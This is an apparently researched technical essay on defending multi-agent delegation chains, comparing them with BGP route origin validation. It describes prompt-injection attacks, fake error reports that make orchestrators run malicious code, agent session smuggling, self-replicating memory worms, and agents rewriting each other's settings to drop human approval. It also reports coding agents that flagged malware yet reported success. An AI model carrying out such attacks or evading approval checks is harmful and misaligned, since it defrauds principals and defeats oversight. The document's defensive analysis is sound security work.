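# Securing multi-hop agent delegation chains when an intermediate agent is subverted

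## Delegation chains and the hijacked agent in the middle

A delegation chain is the sequence of parties through which authority over a task passes. A person or organisation, the principal, gives a task to an AI agent. That agent gives part of it to a second agent, which may give part of that to a third. Each handover is a hop. The principal can sign a statement of what the chain may do, and software at the far end can check the signature. An agent in the middle that an attacker has taken over is hard to defend against because it keeps its genuine identity, keys and permissions. Internet routing has a similar structure, in which networks pass on statements that other networks originated, and engineers there have had decades to try remedies.

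### Agents, tokens and checks

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) defines an agent as a system built on a language model that perceives its surroundings, keeps state between turns, plans, and changes its environment by calling tools or communicating with other agents. An agent runs in a loop, described in *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026). The model reads its context (all the text currently in front of it) and proposes an action, the surrounding software executes the action, and the result joins the context for the next round. A web page or invoice that the agent opens therefore enters the same stream of text as its instructions. An attacker can exploit this through prompt injection, placing text in material that the agent will read so that the model treats it as an instruction.

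A tool call is the proposed action written as a structured request, with an operation name and arguments. In an example from the Model Context Protocol maintainers (2026), whose standard connects agents to tools, the operation is "search" and the only argument is the query "otters". The body of the request also identifies the program that sent it, "my-app" version 1.0, but not the person the program is working for. A payment request looks much the same, with a payee and an amount in place of the query.

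Delegation from one agent to another has a separate standard, Agent2Agent (A2A). Google published it in April 2025, and more than 150 organisations now support it, according to Ghumare (2026) in *A2A v1.0*. An agent that offers a service publishes a card, a file at a fixed web address that lists what the agent does and how to reach it. Another agent fetches the card, sends a task, and follows the task through states such as "working" and "completed". By design, the sender cannot see the receiving agent's tools, memory, model or plan, so it has no direct way to notice that someone else now controls that agent. A2A also doesn't show the receiving agent who started the task or which agents have already handled it, according to *A2ABreak* (2026), a security analysis of the protocol. The third agent in a chain can therefore identify the second, but it cannot trace the task back to its origin from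 the protocol alone.

A token carries the principal's authority along the chain. It is a signed data object that an agent presents to show what it may do and for whom. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, an internet standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues for trading one token for another, distinguishes two relationships that a token can express. Under impersonation, the agent becomes indistinguishable from the principal within the rights the token grants. Under delegation, the agent keeps its own identity, and the token typically names both parties. Tokens usually expire, and the standard gives 1,800 seconds as an example lifetime. Many are bearer tokens, meaning that whoever holds one can use it.

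A digital signature protects a token against undetected alteration. The signer uses a secret private key to compute the signature from the token's text. Anyone with the matching public key, which can be shared freely, can then confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly that text. If even one digit of an amount is changed, the check fails. An HMAC also protects against alteration, but it uses the same secret key to create the code and to check it, so any agent in a delegation chain that can check an HMAC can also forge one.

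A token's scope is the set of actions, resources and amounts it permits. Scopes are usually coarse. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, notes that a permission such as "email.send" does not specify a recipient, a limit on content or the task the email is meant to serve. People also tend to delegate by stating a goal. Someone who writes "summarize and send the report" has not said which files, which addresses or by when, and the model chooses the operations.

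The last piece is the enforcement point, software outside the agent that checks each requested action and allows or refuses it. Its position matters more than how sophisticated it is. Developers often write safeguards into the model's instructions, such as "always ask before deleting", but these are just more text in the context, and the model may ignore them or follow injected text that overrides them. Surapani and colleagues treat the model's output as an input to the authorisation decision, never as the decision itself. They also separate two questions that people often confuse: which agent sent the request (authentication), and whether that agent may take this action for this principal (authorisation).

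### How networks pass routes along

The internet is a collection of separately run networks. Each network that exchanges routes with others is an autonomous system (AS) and has its own number. Internet providers, cloud companies, universities and government departments run ASes. Every AS that receives traffic has one or more address blocks, which are ranges of the numeric addresses computers use to reach one another.

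An AS has no central map of where address blocks lie. APNIC's *BGP in 2025* (2026), a yearly review by the Asia-Pacific address registry, summarises how the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) works without one. A network announces its address block to its neighbours. If the new route is better than those a neighbour already has for that block, the neighbour stores it and announces it to its own neighbours, with itself as the next step. Each AS adds its number to the announcement, so a route arrives with a recorded path, a list of the networks that are supposed to have handled it. Two networks in different places will hold different routing tables, and neither is authoritative.

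An automated report to RIPE's *routing-wg* mailing list gives the size of the internet's routing system as measured from one router in Japan on 5 December 2026. It counted 79,972 autonomous systems and 1,089,146 address blocks in IPv4, the older of the two address formats, and the average path was 4.7 networks long. Only 11,244 of the systems, about one in seven, passed on routes for others; the rest appeared only at the start of a path. The report also lists a network that had added its own number to a path 40 times. Operators do this deliberately to make a route look long and therefore unattractive, and they can do it because networks write the entries in the recorded path themselves.

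Which routes a network ought to pass on depends on money. Herdes, Xygkou and Zhang, in *BGP Role model*, an article for the network company Cloudflare, describe the two usual arrangements. A customer pays a provider for access to the rest of the internet. Peers exchange traffic with each other, typically without payment. From this follows a rule with a direction in it:

- A network may announce its own routes, and those it learned from its customers, to anyone.
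- It should announce routes that it learned from a provider or a peer only to its customers.

A route leak occurs when a network passes on a route in a way that its business relationships don't allow. For example, a small company that buys access from two large providers might pass a route it received from the first on to the second. The second provider may then send traffic for the first through the small company, which earns nothing for carrying it and may not have the capacity. This is a leak even if the address block belongs to the network that announced it and every entry in the path is true.

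A route that a network receives therefore raises three questions: whether the first AS was entitled to announce the address block, whether the networks in the path handled the route in the order listed, and whether each was allowed to pass it to the next. A satisfactory answer to one does not answer the others. The same questions apply to a task that reaches an agent through several other agents, with the principal in place of the first AS and a delegation record in place of the list of AS numbers.

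### Alice's invoices

Alice works in a firm's accounts department and wants the outstanding invoices paid. She signs a grant, valid for one hour, that allows the chain to read the invoice folder, send mail, and pay suppliers on the firm's approved list up to 5,000 dollars in total.

The chain runs from Alice to a planner, then to an invoice agent, then to a payment agent. The planner divides up the work, the invoice agent reads the documents and works out who is owed what, and the payment agent places the orders. Enforcement points stand in front of the folder, the mail system and the payment system. We first assume that the invoice agent holds everything in Alice's grant, although it doesn't need all of it. This assumption is realistic. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) describes a test system, built to represent common practice in agent frameworks, in which the first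 agent receives one broad bearer credential and passes it unchanged to sub-agents and tools.

One of the invoices comes from outside the firm and contains a paragraph meant for whatever software processes it. The invoice agent reads the paragraph and follows it. It is now a subverted agent, serving the attacker's aim while every credential it holds remains genuine. The situation is awkward because Alice did authorise it to read the folder. Surapani and colleagues note that the same resource can be both something the agent is permitted to use and a source of hostile text, and they recommend tracking the flow of authority and the flow of information as two separate graphs.

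The injected paragraph could lead the invoice agent to do any of six things.

1. **Order a payment of 9,000 dollars.** The sum exceeds the total that Alice set.

2. **Have 4,900 dollars paid to an approved supplier to whom the firm owes nothing.** The supplier may be the attacker or an accomplice, or the attacker may simply control the supplier's account.

3. **Read the invoices and mail them to an outsider.** Alice allowed reading and she allowed mailing. Muruaga uses nearly the same pair, reading confidential documents and sending external email, to show how an agent can combine two permitted actions into a result that the principal would have forbidden.

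4. **Pass the task to an agent that Alice's firm never chose.** Strangers are easy to find, since A2A agents publish their cards so that others can discover them.

5. **Join Alice's token to a credential from Bob's task.** Bob is a colleague whose own job runs through the same invoice agent. Both credentials are genuine, but together they record a delegation that neither Alice nor Bob made.

6. **Send a false report up to the planner.** The invoice agent might report, say, that a supplier has changed its bank details. The planner has wider authority than the invoice agent and acts on the report with that authority. Surapani and colleagues include this position in their threat model, as a compromised sub-agent that induces the agent above it to leave the delegated task.

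### The forger, the thief and the insider

Three quite different adversaries could be behind a bad request made in Alice's name.

Signatures are designed to stop an outsider from forging a token. The forger does not have Alice's private key and cannot feasibly compute it from her public key, so he cannot produce a grant that passes the check. Dantuluri and Sundi built a broker that issues tokens and checks every tool call against them. They tested it with 200,000 random and altered tokens, and it accepted none. Both work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles, but that matters little here because any correctly written check should give the same result.

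A stolen token still has a valid signature, so checking the signature does not stop a thief from replaying it. To prevent replay, designers shorten the token's life, include a number that the receiver will accept only once, or bind the token to a key that whoever presents it must prove they hold. In *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems*, Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska (2026) tested forgery and replay on a mock medical reimbursement that passed from a client through a patient's agent and a hospital's agent to an insurer's agent. Their prototype rejected 14 of 15 manipulations. The one it accepted, in a test of the path check alone, added a permission partway along the chain, because that check compared the order of the participants but not their permissions. In 100 attempts each, the prototype rejected every false sender, every repeated request and every reused authorisation record.

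Both kinds of defence depend on some difference between the attacker and the legitimate party. A forger lacks the key, and a thief either lacks it too or presents a number that the receiver has already marked as used. A subverted agent shows neither sign, because it signs with its own key and its requests are fresh, intact and from the right sender. The injected text does not have to extract the key, since the program around the model usually does the signing and will sign whatever request the model proposes. Proof that an agent possesses a key makes replay harder, but as Surapani and colleagues put it, such proof does not establish that the model selected the tool for an authorised purpose. Security researchers have long called this general pattern the confused deputy, in which someone without the necessary authority induces a program that legitimately has it to act for them.

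In a separate experiment with an insider of this sort, Donno and colleagues gave the hospital's agent its ordinary signing key and the shared HMAC secret that protected the authorisation record. The agent raised the maximum reimbursement from 120 euros to 9,000, recomputed the code over the altered record, added its own legitimate entry to the delegation path and signed a new request. Every check passed, including those in the insurer's application. The weakness was the shared secret, because a valid code proved only that one of the secret's holders had written the record, and the hospital's agent was one of them. In the invoice example, only Alice has the key that signed the grant, so the invoice agent starts from a weaker position than the hospital's agent did. This result therefore does not show what every subverted agent can achieve.

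A smaller result from Dantuluri and Sundi is closer to the invoice agent's situation. Their broker binds each token to a workload identity, a credential that identifies a particular running program. An attacker who could present the victim's identity along with the stolen token succeeded. They had expected this and report it as an assumption of the design. A hijacked agent meets this condition from the start because it presents its own identity.

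The adversaries can also work together or be the same attacker. According to *A2ABreak*, a compromised intermediate agent can keep the credentials that pass through it and replay them beyond the delegation their owner intended. Whoever hijacks the invoice agent may therefore also be able to steal the tokens it handles.

Researchers differ over how powerful an attacker to assume. Muruaga's attacker can plant text, take complete control of one agent in the chain, watch which requests succeed, and keep this influence throughout a session, but cannot forge signatures, break into the enforcement point or operate across sessions. Dantuluri and Sundi allow the attacker to control the output of any agent's model, and require that even then no agent can exceed the authority explicitly delegated to it. Both descriptions cover most of what the invoice agent might do. But if Alice's and Bob's tasks run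 as separate sessions, joining Alice's token to Bob's credential requires an attacker who can operate across sessions, which Muruaga rules out.

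## How agents in a chain are hijacked, and how far it spreads

Many multi-agent systems have an orchestrator, a coordinating agent that assigns work and chooses the next step from the reports that come back. Alice's planner is one. Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, attacked such systems through those reports. They distinguish the data that agents exchange, such as the contents of a file, from the metadata, such as error messages and progress updates. The orchestrator bases its decisions on the metadata and has little means of checking what a sub-agent tells it.

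Their simplest attack starts when a user asks the system to open a file. The orchestrator gives the job to a file-reading agent. The attacker has put a fake error message in the file, claiming that the system lacks permission to read the file and must run it as a program instead. The file-reading agent passes this message to the orchestrator, which treats it as a normal report from a trusted sub-agent and tells a code-execution agent to run the file. The program gives the attacker remote control of the computer.

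Triedman and colleagues tried the attack on three open-source frameworks, AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT, using GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Crew AI worked only with the two OpenAI models. In the main test, a web page led the system to download the hostile file. The researchers ran each pairing of orchestrator and model 60 times, ten for each combination of two wordings of the user's request and three fake error messages. Averaged over models, the attacker's program ran in 45 to 64% of attempts, depending on the orchestrator, and individual pairings ranged from 2% to 100%. Prompt injections from earlier research succeeded at most 1% of the time on the systems where the researchers tried them.

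The models' own safeguards gave little protection. When a user openly asked for the malicious program, GPT-4o refused 72% of the time and never ran it. When the request was disguised as an error report, systems built on GPT-4o ran the program in 58 to 90% of attempts. In several Crew AI runs, the coding agent flagged the program as malicious in warnings beside the code but still reported success to the orchestrator, which then ordered it to execute the code.

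All four models are now old, and the experiments took place in a laboratory. A newer test supports the same conclusion, though its conditions favoured the attacker. According to ThreatCluster, a security news aggregator, researchers set traps for ten AI tools that probe networks for weaknesses, using six models that included Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The worker agent ran the planted program in 97.8% of completed runs, and the researchers also described how an attacker could move from the worker to the orchestrator. But downloading and running unfamiliar programs is close to what these tools ordinarily do, so the figure can't be assumed to hold for an agent that reads invoices.

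### Down, up and sideways

The fake error message travelled up, from a sub-agent to the agent that had delegated the work. Hostile text can also travel down to a delegate, or sideways between agents that never communicate but use the same files. These routes work because a delegator has to act on its delegates' results, a delegate has to act on its delegator's instructions, and any agent has to load the settings it finds on its machine.

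Unit 42's *When an Attacker Meets a Group of Agents* documents an attack that passed down the chain. Unit 42 is the research group of Palo Alto Networks, which sells protection against such attacks. Its researchers used a sample application on Amazon Bedrock, a service for building agents, in which a supervisor agent directs three others that handle energy forecasts, solar panels and peak load. Acting as an ordinary user of the chatbot, they got the supervisor to describe the other agents and then to forward a message, word for word, to the solar panel agent. That agent filed a fraudulent support ticket granting the attacker a refund and credits. Every agent ran on Amazon's Nova Premier model, with Bedrock's filters off. When the researchers switched on the built-in filter for prompt attacks, it blocked every attack they had tried.

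The downward route is even easier in Alice's chain, because a subverted invoice agent can send the payment agent an ordinary-looking order. The payment agent will then do harm without being hijacked itself.

Unit 42 demonstrated the upward route in 2025 with an attack it calls agent session smuggling. A2A lets two agents converse over several turns and remember the earlier ones. When a client agent asks a malicious remote agent for help, the remote agent inserts extra instructions between the client's request and the final answer, according to a summary by HackTricks, a security reference site. The user does not see those turns, and the client may leak data or use its tools without permission. Unlike a hostile invoice, which is a fixed text with one chance to work, the remote agent can adapt each message to the client's last reply.

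Hijacking can also spread sideways, through the settings files of coding agents that share a machine. The security researcher Johann Rehberger first showed that injected text could make GitHub Copilot edit its own settings so that it no longer asked a person for approval before acting. Developers responded by stopping agents from changing their own settings. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) explains that this failed when Rehberger tried two agents on one machine, such as Copilot and Claude Code, because each could still rewrite the other's settings. Rehberger named the attack cross-agent privilege escalation. *Privilege Escalation via Confused Deputies in Coding Agents* (Kaplan, 2026) describes the same attack, discovered independently, and reports that it still worked in March 2026, although agents had become better at protecting themselves. The two agents exchange no messages, so an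 enforcement point that checks only messages between them would miss the attack.

All of these were demonstrations by researchers on systems they controlled. *Agents of Chaos* comes a little closer to ordinary use. Twenty researchers spent two weeks interacting with agents that had real email accounts, persistent memory and the ability to run commands. The eleven resulting case studies include unsafe behaviour that spread from one agent to another. Evidence from outside laboratories is thinner. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) cites a count of 506 posts containing prompt injections within 72 hours on Moltbook, a social network for agents. Those were real attempts, but the count does not show how many agents followed the injected instructions. The same paper relays a report from OpenAI that injections which copy themselves into emails, files and Slack messages emerged while the company was training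 its models against attacks. According to OpenAI, they had no effect outside simulated tools. None of these cases is a confirmed theft in which a criminal's text travelled along a delegation chain.

### How many hops an attack survives

Self-spreading prompts date back at least to 2024. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey, describes two early examples. In Prompt Infection, by Lee and Tiwari, a compromised agent copied the hostile prompt into its messages to other agents. According to Triedman and colleagues, this attack led systems running GPT-4o to take harmful actions more than 80% of the time. In the other example, Agent Smith, by Gu and colleagues, agents passed on an image that overrode their safety training.

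The main obstacle to a long chain of infections is that agents usually summarise what they read rather than copy it, which weakens the attacker's instruction. *AgentWorm* (2026) measured this in 90 chains of up to five hops. As successive models reworded the hostile text, a coordinator's order became a peer's suggestion and the technical details became vaguer. When the agents passed on a fixed web link or a file of reusable instructions, no model rewrote the text, and the average chain ran for more than four hops. In a separate test, the researchers restarted infected agents five times, and no agent removed the hostile text once it was in its configuration file.

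*Share-Borne AI Virus* contains the most detailed measurements. It simulates offices and households in which each person has an assistant with a private memory. The assistants cannot contact one another. They only read and write documents at the request of their users, who exchange the documents. The attacker plants text in one document. To spread, the text has to enter the first assistant's memory, reappear in something that assistant later writes for an unrelated purpose, and enter the memory of another assistant that reads it.

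The researchers got around rewording by using planted text with instructions to send every document the assistant writes through the attacker's outside server, which inserts a fresh copy of the full text. They tuned the wording separately for each of four models on 12 practice workflows, then froze it and ran it twice on each of 36 new workflows with new malicious goals. The simulations had 3 to 12 assistants. The table gives the share of runs in which the attack reached each hop, where hop 1 means that an assistant took up the attacker's goal from the original document.

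| Model | Hop 1 | Hop 2 | Hop 3 | Hop 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 80% | 57% | 40% | 24% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 78% | 67% | 61% | 44% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 99% | 92% | 88% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | 93% | 93% | 76% |

An assistant counted as infected if its memory kept the attacker's goal, and some goals were as harmless as a preference for a soft drink. The table therefore measures how far control spreads, not how much damage it causes. However, 96 to 100% of infected assistants performed the upload to the attacker's server, which was harmful in itself. The upload works only if assistants can contact any server, as they could by default in OpenClaw, the software tested. Limiting them to a short list of permitted servers would block it.

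In larger simulations, with 30 assistants and three planted documents, the attack reached 60 to 80% of the assistants running GPT-5.6 Luna and 90 to 100% of those running GPT-OSS-120B or DeepSeek-V4-Pro. More than half of the infected assistants infected nobody, while the most prolific fifth caused 69% of the transmissions. In one run, a single document led to 22 of the 30 infections and was still infecting new readers 41 time steps after an assistant wrote it. Wiping an assistant's memory does not end the outbreak, because the next infected document can start it again.

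*INFA-Guard* (2026) reports a similar problem with clean-up. It compared a defence that dealt only with the agents that started an attack with one that also dealt with the agents they had since persuaded. Under the narrower defence, attack success was 11% higher for attacks through memory and 30% higher for attacks through tools. The source may also be hard to find. Microsoft Research attacked a network of agents and observed that hostile information can pass through a series of unaware agents, none of which can tell where it came from.

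Some evidence also suggests that the spread can be limited. *Mind Viruses* (2026) examined goals and ideas that agents spread by openly persuading one another, through messages and through files that outlast any one agent's context. These goals and ideas failed to spread to agents whose developers had explicitly warned them about self-propagating ideas. Microsoft Research also saw a small fraction of agents adopt cautious habits that limited how far attacks spread.

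### How well current models resist

A model's resistance to prompt injection can vary widely between settings. In tests of Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), all 200 injection attempts failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and by the 200th attempt the attacker had broken through in 78.6% of cases, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. The trade outlet VentureBeat took these figures from the system card, the safety report that the developer, Anthropic, publishes with each model.

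Yet Willison (2026) reports that about 6,000 attempts all failed when someone invited the public to extract a secret from an Opus 4.6 agent by email. The agent had been given written rules against obeying instructions in emails. The senders also had no obvious way to see how close they had come, which probably mattered as much as the rules. An adaptive attacker, who sees the result of each attempt and revises the next, is a much harder test.

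Later models do better under adaptive attack. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy, quotes an attack success rate of 0.41% against Claude Fable 5 and 2.09% against Claude Opus 4.8 in coding tasks, with 200 attempts per scenario. According to Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5, released with Fable 5 in June, had the best result up to then on a benchmark from the testing company Gray Swan. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, shows that the model matched or beat Claude Opus 5 on every prompt injection test it reports. But when tested without production safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than the other models in the comparison. This could matter in a chain because an attacker's order may reach a delegate as a request from its delegator.

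*GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an automated adaptive attacker, which OpenAI trained against a range of defending models with a reward for each successful attack. In a copy of a Gray Swan competition, GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, while human attackers had broken it in 13%. So a large part of GPT-5.1's apparent resistance came from the limits of the people attacking it. OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 Sol against GPT-Red's attacks. It fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, though the rate may be this low partly because the model was trained against this particular attacker.

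GPT-Red also attacked a working system, an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office. It practised on a simulated copy until its attacks succeeded, then used them on the real agent. It cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, had the agent order a new item worth over 100 dollars and offer that for 50 cents too, and cancelled another customer's order. Criminals could rehearse the same way against any agent built from publicly available parts.

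In the Gray Swan competition, 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts to attack 13 leading models. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports that every model failed at least some of the time. To win, an attacker had to hijack the agent without the user noticing. The planner in Alice's chain is in much the same position as that user, because it sees the invoice agent's report but not the work behind it.

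### The arithmetic of exposure

Suppose n agents in a chain each read outside material, and each has probability p of being hijacked by hostile text in it. If the hijackings are independent, the probability that none of the agents is hijacked is (1 − p)^n, so the probability that at least one is hijacked is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Chance per agent (p) | 3 agents | 10 agents | 50 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
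| 0.05% | 0.15% | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| 1% | 3.0% | 9.6% | 39.5% |
| 5% | 14.3% | 40.1% | 92.3% |
| 17.8% | 44.5% | 85.9% | over 99.9% |

The top row uses GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate against GPT-Red, and the bottom row uses the single-attempt rate for Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface. The two middle rows are illustrations. All four rows assume that every agent encounters a hostile text, although most documents are harmless.

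Only one agent in Alice's chain reads outside material, so the risk from that material grows with the number of documents it reads, not the number of agents. By the same formula, an agent with a failure rate of 0.05% that reads 1,000 hostile invoices over its working life has about a 39% chance of obeying at least one.

Independence is a poor assumption, however. If each attempt against Opus 4.6 had a separate 17.8% chance of success, ten attempts would succeed at least once 86% of the time, and 200 would be practically certain to. The measured rate after 200 attempts was 78.6%. Attacks evidently succeeded quickly in some situations and failed every time in others, so a failed attempt suggests that the next will probably fail too.

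Agents that share a model are linked in this way. Suppose three agents each have a 1% chance of obeying a given text. If they are independent, the attacker hijacks at least one about 3% of the time and all three one time in a million. If they run the same model and react identically, the attacker hijacks all three 1% of the time and otherwise none. Here, sharing a model makes a breach about a third as likely, but a total breach 10,000 times as likely. This weakens any design in which one agent checks another's work.

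Agents that pass text along are linked more directly, because hijacking one exposes the next. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, an attack on GPT-5.6 Luna that had reached one hop went on to the next with an estimated probability of 0.71. If the first agent in a chain of three has a 1% chance of being hijacked and each later hop has a 0.71 chance of following, the attacker controls all three about once in 200 attempts. This is true even if the second and third agents read no outside material, in which case the simple formula would give them no risk. The 0.71 comes from an attack tuned to one model with the help of an outside server, so the number would differ for another chain, but any realistic value leaves the risk far above one in a million.

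### Whether better models will end the problem

Many people expect prompt injection to fade as models improve, and the trend supports this. One family of attacks OpenAI discovered with an early version of GPT-Red succeeded over 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 but succeeds less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. Willison, long a sceptic of such defences, now thinks developers' training is making these attacks much harder. If attack success rates keep falling at this pace, a chain that reads a few dozen outside documents a day might run for years without an incident.

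Almost all of this progress concerns a single agent facing hostile material from outside, and this resistance does not reliably carry over to messages from other agents. *Propagating Unsafe Actions in LLM Controlled Multi-Robot Collaboration via Single Robot Compromise* (2026) tested both. GPT-5.1 scored a perfect 100 for resisting hostile prompts. But once one robot in the team was compromised, the same model scored 0.62 for passing on malicious messages and 0.77 for obeying them, where 1 is the worst score. Chains of several hops were more common with the advanced models than with the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo.

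A more capable orchestrator can even help the attacker. Triedman and colleagues tested a multi-step attack in which Crew AI systems gathered a user's personal data and sent it out. The attack generally worked better with GPT-4o as the orchestrator than with the weaker GPT-4o mini. They suggest that a more capable orchestrator carries out a long series of instructions more reliably, including an attacker's.

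A principal also can't count on every agent in the chain running the best model. Delegation often crosses company boundaries, and A2A doesn't reveal which model each agent runs. A firm may choose a model that resists hijacking for its planner and still depend on a supplier's agent that runs a cheaper, less resistant one.

Chu's survey, which covers work up to April 2026, also found no benchmark for slow attacks that build up across sessions, so until recently nobody could say whether models were improving against them. *Share-Borne AI Virus* now provides one such measurement and some idea of what an attack costs. The researchers needed 4,002 trial jobs to find wording that spread through GPT-5.6 Luna. They stopped testing Grok 4.6 after 571 jobs because of the cost, when the attack was reaching a second hop about a fifth of the time. They take this as a sign that stronger models make a working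 attack more expensive but not impossible.

That reading seems right for now, and it means the likely attacker is well funded, since a casual one will give up. A well-funded attacker needs to search for effective wording only once, because the wording that finally worked on Luna also worked for goals and workflows that were not part of the search. Designers of delegation chains should therefore expect hijacks to become rare, but should still decide what a hijacked intermediate agent can do.

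## What a signature at the origin proves

Origin authorisation proves that a network was entitled to start a route, or that a principal was entitled to start a task with a given scope. It has a longer record in routing, where engineers have defined exactly what the proof consists of and researchers have measured how many networks supply it and how many check it.

### The check on one address block

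A route origin authorisation (ROA) is a signed statement in which the holder of an address block names an AS that may originate routes to it. *A Profile for Route Origin Authorizations (ROAs)* (Snijders, Maddison and colleagues, 2024) gives the current format. The holder's right to sign comes from a chain of certificates that starts with the five regional registries that allocate internet addresses and ties each block to its holder's public key. The whole system is called the Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI).

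Routers do none of the cryptography. *RPKI* (Schulmann, Vogel and Waidner, 2024) describes the separate software that each network runs to download the world's ROAs, verify their signatures and give the routers a plain list of which networks may originate which address prefixes.

*The Use of maxLength in the Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI)* (Gilad, Goldberg and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an organisation that holds the address block 192.168.0.0/16 and runs AS 64496. The number after the slash is how many leading bits, out of 32, all addresses in the block share, so a /16 contains 65,536 addresses and a /24 contains 256. The organisation announces the whole block and also a smaller block within it, 192.168.225.0/24. It signs a ROA that lists only those two blocks.

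Route origin validation (ROV) is the comparison of an incoming route with the list. Mohapatra, Scudder and colleagues (2013), in *BGP Prefix Origin Validation*, define it in two steps. A ROA entry covers a route if the announced block is the same as the entry's block or lies inside it. The entry matches the route if it covers it, the announced block is no smaller than the entry permits, and the AS at the origin of the route is the one the entry names. Every route then gets one of three results:

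- **Valid:** at least one entry matches the route.
- **Invalid:** at least one entry covers the route, but none matches it.
- **Not found:** no entry covers the route.

The table applies these rules to five announcements. AS 64511 is an attacker, and nobody has signed a ROA for the block that begins with 10. Paths list the most recent network first, so the origin is the last number.

| Announced block | Recorded path | Result | Reason |
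|---|---|---|---|
| 192.168.0.0/16 | 64496 | Valid | The block and the origin both match |
| 192.168.0.0/16 | 64511 | Invalid | The ROA names a different AS |
| 192.168.0.0/24 | 64496 | Invalid | The ROA doesn't list this smaller block |
| 10.0.0.0/16 | 64511 | Not found | No ROA covers the block |
| 192.168.0.0/16 | 64511, 64496 | Valid | The last number is 64496 |

The last row shows a forged-origin hijack. AS 64511 has no connection to AS 64496, but it announces a made-up path with AS 64496 as the origin and itself as the next network. The check passes because AS 64496 is entitled to originate the block. AS 64496 never signed this announcement or any other. A ROA is a standing permission that anyone can read, so the attacker only has to name the network it authorizes.

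Mohapatra and colleagues admit this in the standard, where they advise readers to think of ROV more as protection against misconfiguration than as security in the strong sense. That protection is still useful, because an operator who mistypes an address block will not usually also forge a path.

A hijacker can get more traffic when the ROA permits blocks that the network doesn't announce. With the ROA above, the false route competes with the real one, and its path is one network longer, so many routers will prefer the real one. But a ROA can include a maximum length, which permits every smaller block down to a given size. If the organisation had signed for the /16 and everything inside it down to a /24, the attacker could announce 192.168.0.0/24 with AS 64496 at the origin. AS 64496 never announces that block separately, and routers always prefer the most specific route, so the attacker would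 receive all the traffic for those 256 addresses. In measurements from June 2017 that Gilad and colleagues cite, 12% of the blocks in ROAs had a maximum length that permitted smaller ones, and 84% of these were open to this attack. They recommend signing only for blocks that the network actually announces.

### How many networks sign, and how many check

Address holders have now signed for most IPv4 routes. APNIC's *Routing security in APAC* (2026) reports that in February 2026, 60.3% of IPv4 routes were valid, 37.7% were not found and 2.0% were invalid. The valid share had risen by about six percentage points in a year.

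Far fewer networks act on the result. APNIC found ROV in effect at only 26.6% of its measurement points. The share was 61.3% in the region of ARIN, the North American registry, and 13.2% in APNIC's own region. In Indonesia, ROAs covered 90.6% of IPv4 routes by late 2025, but enforcement was just over 22%. Under the standard, a router may not discard a route for being invalid unless an operator has configured it to. Signing a ROA takes little effort and carries little risk, but an operator who starts rejecting invalid routes may cut off paying customers whose records are wrong, so many put it off.

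The most widely quoted figures on enforcement come from *RoVista* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2023), which covered more than 28,000 ASes. It tested whether computers in each AS could exchange traffic with addresses that were reachable only through invalid routes. It found no ROV in 36.2% of the ASes and full protection in 12.3%. The rest were protected against some invalid routes but not others, for example because one of a network's providers filtered and another didn't. The data run from December 2021 to September 2023, but Servillo, Spadaccino and colleagues still relied on them in an August 2026 summary of their survey of routing security.

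*RoVista+* (Chung, 2026), a newer project by some of the same researchers, separates networks that filter routes themselves from networks that only benefit from another network's filtering. The team announced its own address block, published a ROA that deliberately named the wrong AS, and showed the ROA to one network's checking software at a time. If a network then lost contact with the block, either that network or a provider it sat behind was rejecting the route. Of 21,827 ASes, 2,942 (13%) had protection and 1,127 (5%) filtered for themselves. These results and the 12.3% from 2023 don't show a trend because the methods differ too much.

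These percentages understate the protection, because large networks do much of the filtering for small ones. When Comcast, a large American provider, rejected the test route, 94 ASes simultaneously lost contact with it. The network-monitoring company Kentik finds that invalid routes rarely reach more than a third of the internet. A check in the right place can protect many parties that do no checking, and this should hold for delegation too. If the payment system verifies Alice's grant, it doesn't matter for payments whether the planner or the invoice agent checked it.

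Servillo and colleagues expect that as more networks check route origins and reject invalid routes, plain hijacks will become less rewarding and attackers will turn to attacks that nobody checks for. They base this on ordinary economic reasoning, not on observations of attackers. The forged-origin hijack is an obvious candidate, since it requires only one extra number in the path.

### A signed envelope for agents

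Michalak (2026), in *Agent Route Origin Authorization (AgentROA)*, applies the same idea to agents and borrows the name. The document is an Internet-Draft, a proposal submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards. Its central object is an envelope that the organisation running the agents issues and signs at the start of a session. For Alice's task, the main fields would look like this:

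| Field | Alice's envelope |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | Read the invoice folder, send mail, pay a supplier |
| Budget ceiling | 5,000 US dollars |
| Expiry | One hour after issue |
| Onward delegation | A maximum number of hops, and whether the task may leave the organisation |
| Policy hash | A fingerprint of the firm's current payment policy |
| Signature | Made with the firm's authorising key |

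A capability is the name of a server joined to the name of a tool, such as "mcp:payments.pay". The policy hash is a short string computed from the full policy document. If the firm revises the policy, the hash in the old envelope no longer matches and the gateway rejects the envelope.

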